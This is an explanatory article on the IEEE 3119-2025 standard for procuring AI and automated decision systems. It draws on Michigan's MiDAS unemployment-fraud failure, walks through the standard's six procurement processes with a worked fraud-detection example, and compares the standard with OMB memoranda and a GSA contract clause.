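# IEEE 3119-2025, the standard for buying AI and automated decision systems

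## Why AI purchasing got its own standard, and what the standard covers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 3119-2025, the *IEEE Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*, on 23 May 2025. Procurement here means the whole purchase, from working out the need to overseeing the signed contract. An automated decision system (ADS) is software that makes a decision about people or replaces part of a human judgment about them. It can be a set of programmed rules with no machine learning. IEEE (2025) presents the 177-page standard as a way for purchasing teams to identify, rank and control the risks that set AI apart from other technology.

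*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, a study of US cities by Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), points out that governments do not build most of the AI tools they use. For a tool built elsewhere, the purchase is the agency's main chance to set conditions.

### How a public purchase runs, and where AI strains it

*AI and Procurement*, a New York University (NYU) primer by Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), divides a typical public purchase into six steps. The agency defines a need. It then writes a request for proposals, a common type of solicitation (the document that states a buyer's requirements and invites vendors to bid). Vendors send in proposals and budgets, an official with purchasing power picks one, the two sides negotiate a contract, and the vendor carries it out. Practice is often messier. An agency short of technical staff may let a vendor or consultant define the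 need, or even persuade it that a need exists, and then nobody checks whether an AI system is the best answer.

The sequence suits goods that a buyer can specify in advance and inspect on delivery. AI is harder to inspect because vendors can often use trade law to keep their training data and models secret. Yet a vendor's choices about which data to use, which populations to test on and what goal to optimize settle policy questions that the agency would normally decide. Sloane and colleagues illustrate this with a system that the US Department of Agriculture sought in 2002 to catch fraud in the food stamp program. The software flagged unusual transactions, such as large purchases minutes apart. The department used these flags to bar some grocery stores in Muslim East African communities, whose customers in fact shopped in groups and bought meat in bulk to freeze. The software found anomalies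 as designed, but the mistake was to equate anomalies with fraud, which a purchasing officer has little chance to notice when comparing bids.

An AI system's performance also depends on the data it meets in use, so some faults appear only after it is deployed. A contract that fixes every requirement at the start and treats delivery as the end makes no provision for finding them. Long contracts make this worse. The Federation of American Scientists warns that badly written ones can entrench opacity, weak accountability and vendor lock-in (dependence on a supplier that is too costly to replace) for years or decades.

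The contract binds the agency and the vendor, but someone who loses a benefit because of the software did not sign it and had no say in its terms. The agency and the vendor also have little reason to act on that person's behalf. Sloane and colleagues observe that vendors answer mainly to shareholders and that purchasing staff gain no career benefit from changing established procedures.

### Michigan's MiDAS

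Michigan's unemployment agency bought a system that clearly shows some of these problems but hardly shows others. After the 2008 recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's auditor found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The state hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, to help write the request for proposals, and in early 2010 hired it to manage the project too. On 29 August 2011, the state signed a contract with FAST Enterprises to configure the company's off-the-shelf product for the agency. In December 2012, SAS Institute contracted to supply fraud-detection software that would feed into the system. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. Bridge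 Michigan puts its cost at $52 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described how it worked:

1. When an employer's wage records did not match a claimant's file, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. Failure to answer in time (ten days online, fourteen on paper) led by default to a finding of deliberate fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even from a claimant who denied any intent to mislead. Nothing in the program could assess intent.
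3. The software issued notices and a bill for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, collection began, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire reached her online account in May 2014, and she says she never saw it. A year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

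Most accounts cite a 93% error rate, which comes from a partial review of cases that the computer had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had checked 22,427 of them and overturned 20,965. In August 2017 the agency finished a fuller review of 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. By MIRS News Service's count, the agency reversed 43,928 of these findings, about seven in ten. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator took part. The court found that staff who decided cases worked from the same decision rules as the software. Adding a person to the process therefore did not add an independent judgment.

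What a purchasing standard could have changed depends partly on who was at fault. The agency wrote the decision rules, and FAST coded them. CSG had advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, although it also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. According to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a former director of the agency who later ran its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody listened. Because the agency wrote the rules itself, MiDAS is weak evidence about secret models or systems that drift after delivery. It is much better evidence of a badly defined need, because the agency set out to find fraud and bought software that found discrepancies. It also shows what happens without effective monitoring,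 since the automatic findings ran for 22 months before the agency switched them off in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that they broke federal rules.

Redress took far longer. The State of Michigan announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Legislators banned fraud findings that rest solely on a computer-identified discrepancy and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%, the latter according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*. After Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, the state agreed to settle a class action that began in 2015 for $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024 to the settlement, which covered about 3,200 people. Four claimants who sued the contractors in federal court settled for $180,000,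 according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Michigan has since hired Deloitte to build a replacement system at an expected cost of $78 million.

### From a university primer to a published standard

The NYU primer, which names Michigan's system among its examples of fraud detection gone wrong, inspired the standard. The primer was published on 28 June 2021, after a series of roundtables with specialists in law, data science and public administration. IEEE had supported the project, and John C. Havens, one of the primer's five authors, worked for IEEE's standards arm. The primer identified six areas of tension in AI purchasing: definitions, process, incentives, institutional structures, technology infrastructure and liability. The first problem it listed was that agencies had no shared definitions of AI, risk assessment or audit,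 and a uniform set of definitions became the standard's first stated purpose. Sloane and colleagues also cautioned against believing that procurement alone could change how companies design AI.

Less than three months later, on 23 September 2021, IEEE's Standards Board approved the project as P3119. Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, described its beginnings in IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*. The first roster listed 48 people from twelve countries, most of them from North America, and the group first met on 21 October. Waters has a doctorate in educational psychology and a background in human-centered design. She became interested in the subject through a project at a community health center, where she found that the legal and technical experts did not appreciate how AI changed diagnostics and privacy requirements, and that no standard existed to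 guide them.

Cari Miller, a corporate strategist, was studying the risks of workplace AI for a doctorate. She told NASPO, the US association of state procurement officials, that she had kept asking why employers bought such products in the first place. That question led her to Waters and the working group. She and Waters later founded the AI Procurement Lab, which helped develop IEEE's training course on the standard. The work took three years and eight months from approval to publication.

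Two earlier IEEE projects shaped IEEE 3119. The working group based the purchasing process on the general principles of *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems that puts human well-being first. The other project, IEEE 7000-2021, on which Waters had also worked, gives engineers a procedure for handling ethical concerns while they design a system, so that they consider ethical requirements alongside functional ones. IEEE 3119 applies the same idea to buyers, who usually encounter a product after the main design decisions have been made.

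### What falls inside the scope

IEEE published a narrower standard than it had planned. The table compares the scope in IEEE's 2021 project record with that of the finished text.

| | Project scope, 2021 | Published scope, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bought from a vendor | Covered | Covered, if commercial and under a formal contract or contract framework |
| AI that an agency develops in-house | Covered | No specific guidance |
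| Hybrid public-private development | Covered | No specific guidance |
| AI as a tool for doing procurement | Not mentioned | No guidance |
| Stages | Problem definition, planning, solicitation, critical evaluation of solutions, contract execution | Problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation, contract monitoring |

The narrower scope fits the final list of six stages, since three of them (evaluating the vendor, negotiating the contract and monitoring it) make little sense without a seller. But an agency that builds its own system has to find guidance elsewhere, even though that system may have the same potential for harm.

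The standard's wording is inconsistent about who the buyer is. The scope still refers to "government entities", but the purpose, which in 2021 was to help "agencies" adapt their purchasing, now refers to "organizations". IEEE's course on the standard is aimed at organizations in general, and *How to Manage AI Procurement*, in the Cybersecurity Law Report, presented the standard to companies as something they could use. A private firm can therefore follow it, but the standard's aims of serving the public interest and engaging the public are still those of a public body.

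A typical purchase covered by the standard is a county's contract for commercial software to screen benefit applications. The standard covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. Heavily customized software is harder to classify. MiDAS began as an off-the-shelf product, but the agency supplied the rules that caused the harm, and the scope statement does not specify how much customization of this kind turns a purchase into hybrid development.

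The standard does not cover a model that agency staff build themselves. If they build it on a rented commercial AI service, the standard seems to cover the contract for that service but not what they make with it.

As published, the standard does not apply when a vendor lends a city camera software for a free trial without a formal contract. Yet Waters told NASPO that free pilots from vendors can be dangerous. Once staff have built the product into their work, it is hard to remove, and the city may never have discussed it publicly. Miller described a local project that fitted garbage trucks with AI sensors to find potholes; the sensors began reporting homeless encampments as well. A city that waits for the paid contract before applying the standard may already have lost much of its bargaining power, so a written contract is sensible even for a free pilot.

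### What "voluntary", "consensus" and "process" mean

IEEE 3119 is voluntary, so nobody has to follow it unless a law, policy or contract requires it. A city could, for example, write it into its purchasing rules. US federal agencies must follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, regardless of what IEEE publishes.

The standard is a consensus document, meaning that the volunteers who drafted it had to agree on the text under IEEE's rules. Anyone could join the working group free of charge. That is a reason to think people from different professions could accept the wording, but it is not evidence that the method works in practice. The standard will also lose its active status if it goes ten years without a revision.

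A process standard requires the buyer to define the problem, examine the vendor and the product, and monitor the contract. It leaves others to decide how well the product must perform, whereas a performance standard for fraud software might cap the share of findings that fail on review. An agency could therefore complete every step and still accept a bad error rate, if it had decided beforehand that such a rate was acceptable. In Michigan, these steps would have required officials to write down what they wanted MiDAS to find and to check what it was finding after October 2013, but officials could still have ignored Geskey.

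## The six processes, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract

The six processes of IEEE 3119 follow the order of a purchase: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. IEEE sells the full text, but its public descriptions and writings by Waters and Miller explain what the processes are for. Buying guides from other organizations help show how an agency could carry them out.

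The published standard has six processes because the working group added one for preparing the solicitation. By 2024, the draft had separate processes for evaluating vendors, evaluating solutions, negotiating and monitoring, but none for the solicitation, going by the list in Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*. According to IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, the addition helps teams include requirements specific to AI, such as openness about data, mature governance and the ability to adapt to new regulation. Public buyers generally have to judge bids by the criteria they announced, so an agency that forgets to ask for error rates may be unable to mark a vendor down for withholding them.

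### The risk method and its tools

All six processes use the same risk method. IEEE lists its tasks as identifying, analyzing, evaluating, prioritizing, mitigating and controlling risks specific to AI.

Suppose a state agency wants software to flag fraudulent benefit claims. It identifies the risk that the software will flag honest people whose employers filed wage records late. It analyzes the risk by estimating how often this would happen and how much a delayed payment would hurt, and evaluates it by comparing the estimate with what the agency is prepared to accept. It then prioritizes this risk against others, such as the vendor going bankrupt. To mitigate the risk, the agency has an examiner review every flag before any payment stops. To control it, the agency regularly checks whether examiners are doing these reviews and catching mistakes.

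Waters told NASPO that the standard contains over 26 tools. Most of the 26 in IEEE's training course deal with risk appetite, vendor scoring or risk registers. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a buyer decides in advance to accept. *Risk Management Framework for AI Procurement* (Miller and Waters, 2024) advises setting it at the start of each purchase, because risks vary from system to system. In high-risk fields such as public assistance, Miller and Waters look at how complex the system is and how its results affect people's lives.

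A scoring rubric gives every evaluator the same criteria and scale. A risk register is a running list of risks with their ratings, owners and countermeasures. If someone raises a concern while defining the problem, the register should still show who is responsible for it when the contract comes up for renewal. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training* also offers templates for monitoring contracts. A participant from the drug company GSK mentions learning about contract clauses on intended use, data, algorithmic controls and supervision after deployment.

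### Problem definition

A buyer first identifies the problem and decides whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. Miller told NASPO that the organization should find the root cause, establish what it needs, and then ask whether AI is too risky a way to meet that need. If the risk seems tolerable, the organization must also ask whether it is willing to work to reduce it.

Miller uses "procurement team" to mean not just the purchasing office but also the manager whose program needs the tool, people from IT and legal, and perhaps an ethicist. When an agency buys personnel software, for instance, someone from human resources may be the only person who knows that a union number is sensitive. IT then has to label that data, and the purchasing officer has to write the contract accordingly.

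*Buying AI You Are Also Buying Risk*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, recommends setting a goal such as cutting response times by 20% rather than one such as deploying a chatbot.

The agency in the illustration starts with a request for "an AI fraud detector". Its team consists of the head of claims, a purchasing officer, a data analyst, a lawyer and an experienced examiner, and it consults a legal aid group that represents claimants. They go through last year's overpayments and find that most came from late wage records or honest mistakes on a confusing form, which the agency can rewrite without buying anything. Deliberate fraud accounts for about 1% of claims.

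The team writes a narrow problem statement, which is to help examiners find deliberate fraud without delaying honest claims. In its risk-appetite statement, the agency accepts that examiners will spend time on claims that turn out to be honest, but not that anyone should lose benefits on the software's output alone. The AI-specific risk at this stage is choosing a target because it is easy to measure, even though it isn't what the agency cares about, as Michigan did when MiDAS treated discrepancies as fraud.

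### Solicitation preparation

Before inviting bids, a buyer has to know which safeguards it will provide itself. A vendor will not stop the buyer's staff from misusing the product or run the buyer's process for correcting mistakes, yet Miller told NASPO that organizations often start a purchase assuming they can make the vendor do everything. The table follows the division of control in the Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a comment on a draft federal risk framework.

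| Safeguard | Who controls it | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, algorithms, the developer's own testing | Vendor | Buyer can request disclosure or hire an outside auditor |
| Deployment, input data, everyday use, monitoring | Buyer | Vendor can offer support or seek access and limits through the contract |
| Redress when something goes wrong | Both | The two sides should agree on it in the contract |
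| Updates | Vendor | Buyer can seek controls and limits through the contract |

A stricter contract cannot make up for a lack of examiners to check flags. An agency also has to know its own capacity before it can tell bidders what it needs. The agency in the illustration works out that its staff can properly review 3,000 flags per 100,000 claims and puts that figure in the solicitation.

Buyers are also responsible for the input data. Miller praised the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for using small AI pilots to clean up decades of messy records. The pilots prepared the data for larger projects and let staff learn about AI where mistakes did little harm.

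For the rest of the solicitation, the agency can borrow questions from *13 solicitation tips*, by Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public contracting. They include how a product will work with existing systems, how the agency and vendor will handle audit trails and data deletion, and how the agency could move to another vendor. The agency adds its own requirements for a trial on its past claims and separate error rates for each language in which claimants file.

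An agency may want outside help with these processes. The IEEE Standards Association calls such helpers partners, and its examples are a technology integrator and a nonprofit that runs webinars. Partners mostly work on the early processes, though they can also support negotiation and monitoring. CSG, Michigan's consultancy on MiDAS, would fit this description. An adviser who can expect to manage the project afterwards, as CSG did, has a reason to want the purchase to go ahead. An agency can reduce this conflict of interest by barring anyone who helps write the solicitation from later paid work on the project.

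### Vendor evaluation

IEEE 3119 has separate processes for judging the vendor and judging the product. A buyer can try out the product but has to trust the vendor about much of what happened before the sale and what will happen after it. The Center for Inclusive Change points out that buyers can ask about training data and testing but have little ability to check the answers. Control also returns to the vendor with every update. It therefore matters whether the vendor keeps records of each version, tells customers about faults and investigates complaints. But even a conscientious vendor may sell a tool that does not suit this agency's claims.

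A single combined score would let an impressive demonstration make up for poor governance. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), from ForHumanity, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, likewise has separate evaluations for the vendor, the system and the cost.

A vendor often depends on other companies, which IEEE calls suppliers, for things such as training data and cloud servers. The buyer may never deal with these suppliers, but a fault in the training data can affect every result.

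In the illustration, purchasing, legal and security staff score two bidders on the same rubric. Bidder B is cheaper and gives the better demonstration, but it will not name the supplier of its address data and has no procedure for telling customers about errors. Bidder A names its supplier and shows a log of past changes. B falls below the minimum score for vendors set in the solicitation, so the agency does not consider its price. The agency files the scored rubrics with the evaluators' reasons. It also records in the risk register that A depends on a single company for its address data.

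### Solution evaluation

Bidder A advertises its tool as 95% accurate. The agency's data analyst and examiners test it on 100,000 claims that investigators have already resolved, 1% of which were fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
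| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The tool is right about 94,950 claims, so the advertised figure is true, but 4,950 of its 5,850 flags, or 85%, are wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are fraudulent claims. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate on the same claims.

Let *p* be the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraudulent claims that the tool catches, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the agency's numbers, that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. Catching every fraudulent claim would raise this share only to 17%, whereas cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

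The same formula shows how an honest vendor's test can mislead a buyer. If half the claims in A's own test set were fraudulent, the same tool would be right in 95% of its flags. Some vendors also choose their measures selectively. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it* quotes a UK report in which vendors complained that competitors pick their most flattering measure to win contracts. The report adds that some buyers lack the technical knowledge to tell which measures matter.

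The tool could still help examiners decide which claims to look at first. One in every six or seven flagged claims is fraudulent, compared with one in a hundred picked at random. But a flag is no basis for cutting off anyone's benefits.

But 5,850 flags are nearly twice what the staff can review, so the agency asks A for a stricter setting. The tool now catches 70% of fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. That makes 700 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones, so about 26% of flags are right. Compared with the earlier setting, the agency misses another 200 frauds and spares 2,970 honest people an investigation. Whether that is a good trade is a policy question, which the vendor ends up deciding if the agency leaves the setting to it.

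The evaluation ends in a test report and a decision on whether to go ahead. The Regulatory Review's *A Risk-Based Approach to AI Procurement* argues that a system's risk level should determine how much testing it undergoes, who approves it and how often staff retest it. The head of the agency, rather than the IT department, should probably approve a tool that can delay people's benefits.

### Contract negotiation

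Because of the test results, the agency limits both kinds of error in the contract. The tool must catch at least 70% of fraud and flag no more than 2% of honest claims, measured every quarter on the agency's own cases. A requirement of 95% accuracy would be useless, since software that flagged nobody would meet it.

*AI Procurement* (Miller and Waters, 2023), a contracting guide that draws largely on work by the City of Amsterdam, starts with acceptable and unacceptable uses, then covers data quality and rights, transparency, monitoring and technical audits. In the illustration, the clause on use forbids the agency from stopping a payment or alleging fraud because of a flag alone. This clause binds the buyer, and the lawyer and the head of claims have to agree on it before they ask anything of the vendor.

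The contract needs separate terms for updates, because the vendor can change the product after the agency has tested it. *Appendix F* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, recommends requiring notice of any change, fresh validation after updates and a right to refuse updates that alter the risk. It also recommends that staff always be able to override the system. If an update raised the false-flag rate from 2% to 3%, the system would wrongly flag another 990 honest people in every 100,000 claims, even though overall accuracy would drop by only about one percentage point.

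Contract length and payment also affect how easily the agency can act on bad results. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) lists warning signs that include terms of five years or more with no way to exit, vendor ownership of the buyer's data, and payment for deliverables instead of outcomes. It favors a short first term, with renewal dependent on performance. In fraud detection, paying for outcomes takes some care, because a fee for each flag would reward the vendor for flagging more people.

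The agency will not get everything it asks for. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* cautions that even a very strict contract cannot guarantee safety, and that unrealistic demands about accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. For example, Bidder A refuses to hand over its model but agrees to let an outside auditor examine it and to explain any flag that a claimant appeals. The agency signs a one-year contract on those terms and records in the risk register that its own staff cannot inspect the model.

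### Contract monitoring

During the contract, the buyer decides whether to keep using the system, change how it works or stop. Checking the promised performance is not enough to make that decision. In a story Miller told secondhand and in little detail, detectors mounted on garbage trucks to report potholes to a city's streets department began reporting homeless encampments. A monthly count of correctly identified potholes would not have revealed this, so someone had to notice what else the system was collecting and who was receiving it.

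The benefits agency could face something similar if the police asked for its list of flagged claimants, or if another department began using the flags to choose whom to visit at home. The head of claims therefore reviews who has access to the flags, as well as how many of the flags are correct. The legal aid group passes on complaints from claimants, who may notice a problem before the agency does.

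The agency needs more than one kind of check on the error rates. If the tool performs as it did in the trial, examiners should confirm about 26% of flags as fraud, and a drop to 15% would be a reason to investigate. A rise could also be a bad sign, because examiners may have started to confirm flags without thinking. The agency therefore has a second examiner decide a sample of cases without knowing which ones the tool flagged, an independent check that Michigan did not have.

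Checking flagged claims also cannot reveal the fraud that the tool misses. At the stricter setting, about 300 of the 97,320 unflagged claims are fraudulent. A random check of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about three of them, too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. The agency can pay for a much larger sample or accept a rough estimate, so the 70% catch rate promised in the contract is harder to enforce than the 2% limit.

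The Center for Inclusive Change recommends that a buyer with several AI systems keep an inventory that includes each system's risk score, release notes, contract terms, inspection logs and incidents. The benefits agency could use this inventory to see that false flags rose after a particular update. It could then refuse the next update until the vendor had fixed the fault, or let the contract lapse at the end of the year.

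## How it relates to OMB memoranda and other procurement rules

Federal agencies must follow two memoranda on buying AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Neither mentions IEEE 3119, and as of December 2026 no law, policy or tender appears to require the standard. The memoranda do not cover state agencies such as Michigan's. They also do not bind vendors directly, so an agency has to write OMB's requirements into its contracts.

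### The federal preference for consensus standards

Federal law favors consensus standards in general. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, applies this policy to purchasing and regulation. An agency that uses a government-only standard when a suitable consensus standard exists must explain why. The Act's definition of a technical standard includes related management practices, so a standard on how to buy AI could arguably qualify.

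Circular A-119's preference for voluntary consensus standards matters only once an agency decides that it needs a standard. If a federal department wants all its offices to score AI vendors in the same way, the circular gives it a reason to look at IEEE 3119 before inventing its own method. The department could still reject the standard as impractical, which under the circular can simply mean that it would not meet the program's needs or would be less useful than another standard.

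### M-25-22, the main federal memo on buying AI

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, came out on 3 April 2025, seven weeks before IEEE published its standard. The memo replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's September 2024 memo on the same subject. A companion memo, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued at the end of September 2025 or later, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that.

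The memo covers AI that agencies buy or that others buy for them. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research and any AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests spellings is exempt, but one that the agency buys mainly for its AI features probably isn't.

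IEEE 3119 covers automated decision systems that run on simple rules, but OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. M-25-22 would therefore probably not cover MiDAS, as the federal court described it, even if a federal agency had bought it. An agency buying similar software today could not rely on the memo to require the right questions.

#### Who takes part, and what counts as high-impact

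Each purchase starts with a cross-functional team, which might include specialists in purchasing, IT, security, privacy, civil rights and law. The team lists the risks and identifies reasonably foreseeable uses. As far as practicable, it also makes an initial judgment about whether any of those uses is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the primary basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, access to services, safety or similar interests.

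M-25-21 requires minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency cannot complete the impact assessment without information from the vendor, so OMB tells agencies to state their documentation requirements in the solicitation. If a high-impact use is planned or likely, agencies must also disclose that in the solicitation where practicable.

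The phrase "primary basis" is open to some interpretation. Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a machine-learning tool that flags claims for an examiner to review. Officially, the examiner's judgment is the basis for each decision, but if examiners confirm nearly every flag without looking further, the flags are in effect the basis. The team cannot know before the purchase how examiners will use the tool, so it should probably treat the tool as high-impact from the start.

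#### Testing on data the vendor cannot see

Agencies must test proposed products before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable. The contract must also let them evaluate the system regularly once it is in use, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined itself. OMB adds that this data should not be accessible to the vendor and should resemble the data the system handles in use as closely as possible.

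A vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its product to them, which makes the score a poor guide to how the product will handle new cases. It is just as important that the test data resemble the agency's real data. Hiding the test data from the vendor would not help if, as in the earlier illustration, the data contained far more fraud than the agency's real claims.

OMB allows an agency to have the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", provided that the agency monitors the work closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. This exception could weaken the rule, because agencies without data analysts are the most likely to use it and the least able to check the results.

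#### Data, lock-in and the end of the contract

Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents. For the benefits agency, that would cover both the claimants' records and the tool's flags. An agency that consents gives away something of value, because the vendor could use this material to improve a product it sells to other customers.

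Several of the memo's provisions address vendor lock-in. During market research, the agency looks for obstacles to switching vendors later. It then seeks terms on moving data and models, passing on knowledge, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear pricing. When the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should immediately start working out with the vendor how the data will be transferred, what format it will be in, and when access will end.

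M-25-22 is weaker on updates. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. It asks them only to consider requiring notice of new features. So a federal agency could comply with the memo and still have no right to refuse a harmful update.

### Comparing M-25-22 with the six processes

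M-25-22 also divides a purchase into six stages, but they do not match IEEE's six processes one for one.

| Stage in M-25-22 | Main tasks | Closest process in IEEE 3119 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of requirements | Form the team, list risks, judge whether uses are high-impact | Problem definition |
| Market research and planning | Survey the market, see demonstrations, choose performance measures | None of its own; overlaps with problem definition and solicitation preparation |
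| Solicitation development | Disclose high-impact uses, request documentation, address lock-in | Solicitation preparation |
| Selection and award | Test products, look for new risks, set contract terms | Vendor evaluation, solution evaluation and contract negotiation |
| Contract administration | Authorize the system, monitor it, decide when to retire it | Contract monitoring |
| Contract closeout | Transfer data and settle continuing rights | None of its own |

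IEEE 3119 covers the middle of the purchase in more detail than OMB does. OMB's selection stage combines work that IEEE divides into three processes, and it has no separate step for judging the vendor as a company. An agency that follows only the OMB memo could test a product carefully and still miss that the vendor has no procedure for telling customers about faults.

M-25-22 gives more attention than IEEE 3119 to the end of a contract. Michigan's later decision to replace MiDAS shows why an agency might want a separate closeout stage. The agency needs usable records from the old system for the new one, and a claimant needs them to dispute an old finding. IEEE 3119 has no such stage, so a buyer would have to plan for access to those records while negotiating or monitoring the contract.

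M-25-22 does not instruct the team to consider alternatives to AI, and it describes faster adoption as something agencies are seeking. IEEE 3119's problem definition includes deciding whether to use AI at all, so it is probably the standard's most useful addition for a federal buyer.

OMB's memo also directs agencies to buy American and to maximize their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. It does not explain, for instance, how to classify a product that an American company builds on a foreign model. IEEE's public descriptions of its standard contain no preference for American AI.

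A federal agency can use both documents if it treats the memo as the minimum. M-25-22 requires an initial list of risks, which the agency could keep in a risk register like the one IEEE's course provides. But completing IEEE's steps would not prove compliance with the memo, which has its own requirements, such as the limit on training AI with government data. OMB gave agencies until late December 2025 to update their purchasing procedures, and they could conveniently have adopted parts of the standard as they did so.

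### M-26-04 and the "unbiased AI" requirements

OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The memorandum applies to every large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that agencies buy, for any use except in national security systems.

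New solicitations and orders for these models must include contract requirements on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model does not slant its answers toward an ideology, and its developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

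Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including the model's standing instructions, content filters, bias test results and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulation. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also accepts that a reseller may have less information than the original developer.

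The memo sets no passing score for truthfulness or neutrality. The four required items show what a developer has written about its model and how to complain, but they do not establish how the model behaves. An agency following IEEE's process would have to determine that when evaluating the product. For example, it could ask the model matching questions about two political parties' policies and compare the answers, a method OMB says a vendor might use. Evaluators could still disagree about which differences were bias and which were accurate reporting of facts.

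OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The Pentagon issued templates for these requirements on 20 October 2026. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), they consist of a form for choosing what information to demand, and wording for solicitations and for contracts. Military buyers can adapt the templates but must comply with the underlying policy. No later OMB memo on buying AI appears to have replaced M-26-04, which expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

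### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, standing contracts through which agencies can order commercial products. In 2026 it wrote an AI clause, 552.239-7001. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, GSA proposed the clause under M-25-22.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March and covered all AI capabilities. It defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and cited M-25-22, whose wording is no more precise. It also gave the government broad rights to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose. GSA extended the comment period after requests from industry and postponed adding the clause to its contracts.

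A second draft followed on 17 June. It dropped the broad license and protected vendors' trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also covered only language models that handle government data. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) trace this change through the clause's new title.

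GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and that it took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts on 6 November. The clause is current GSA policy, but formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

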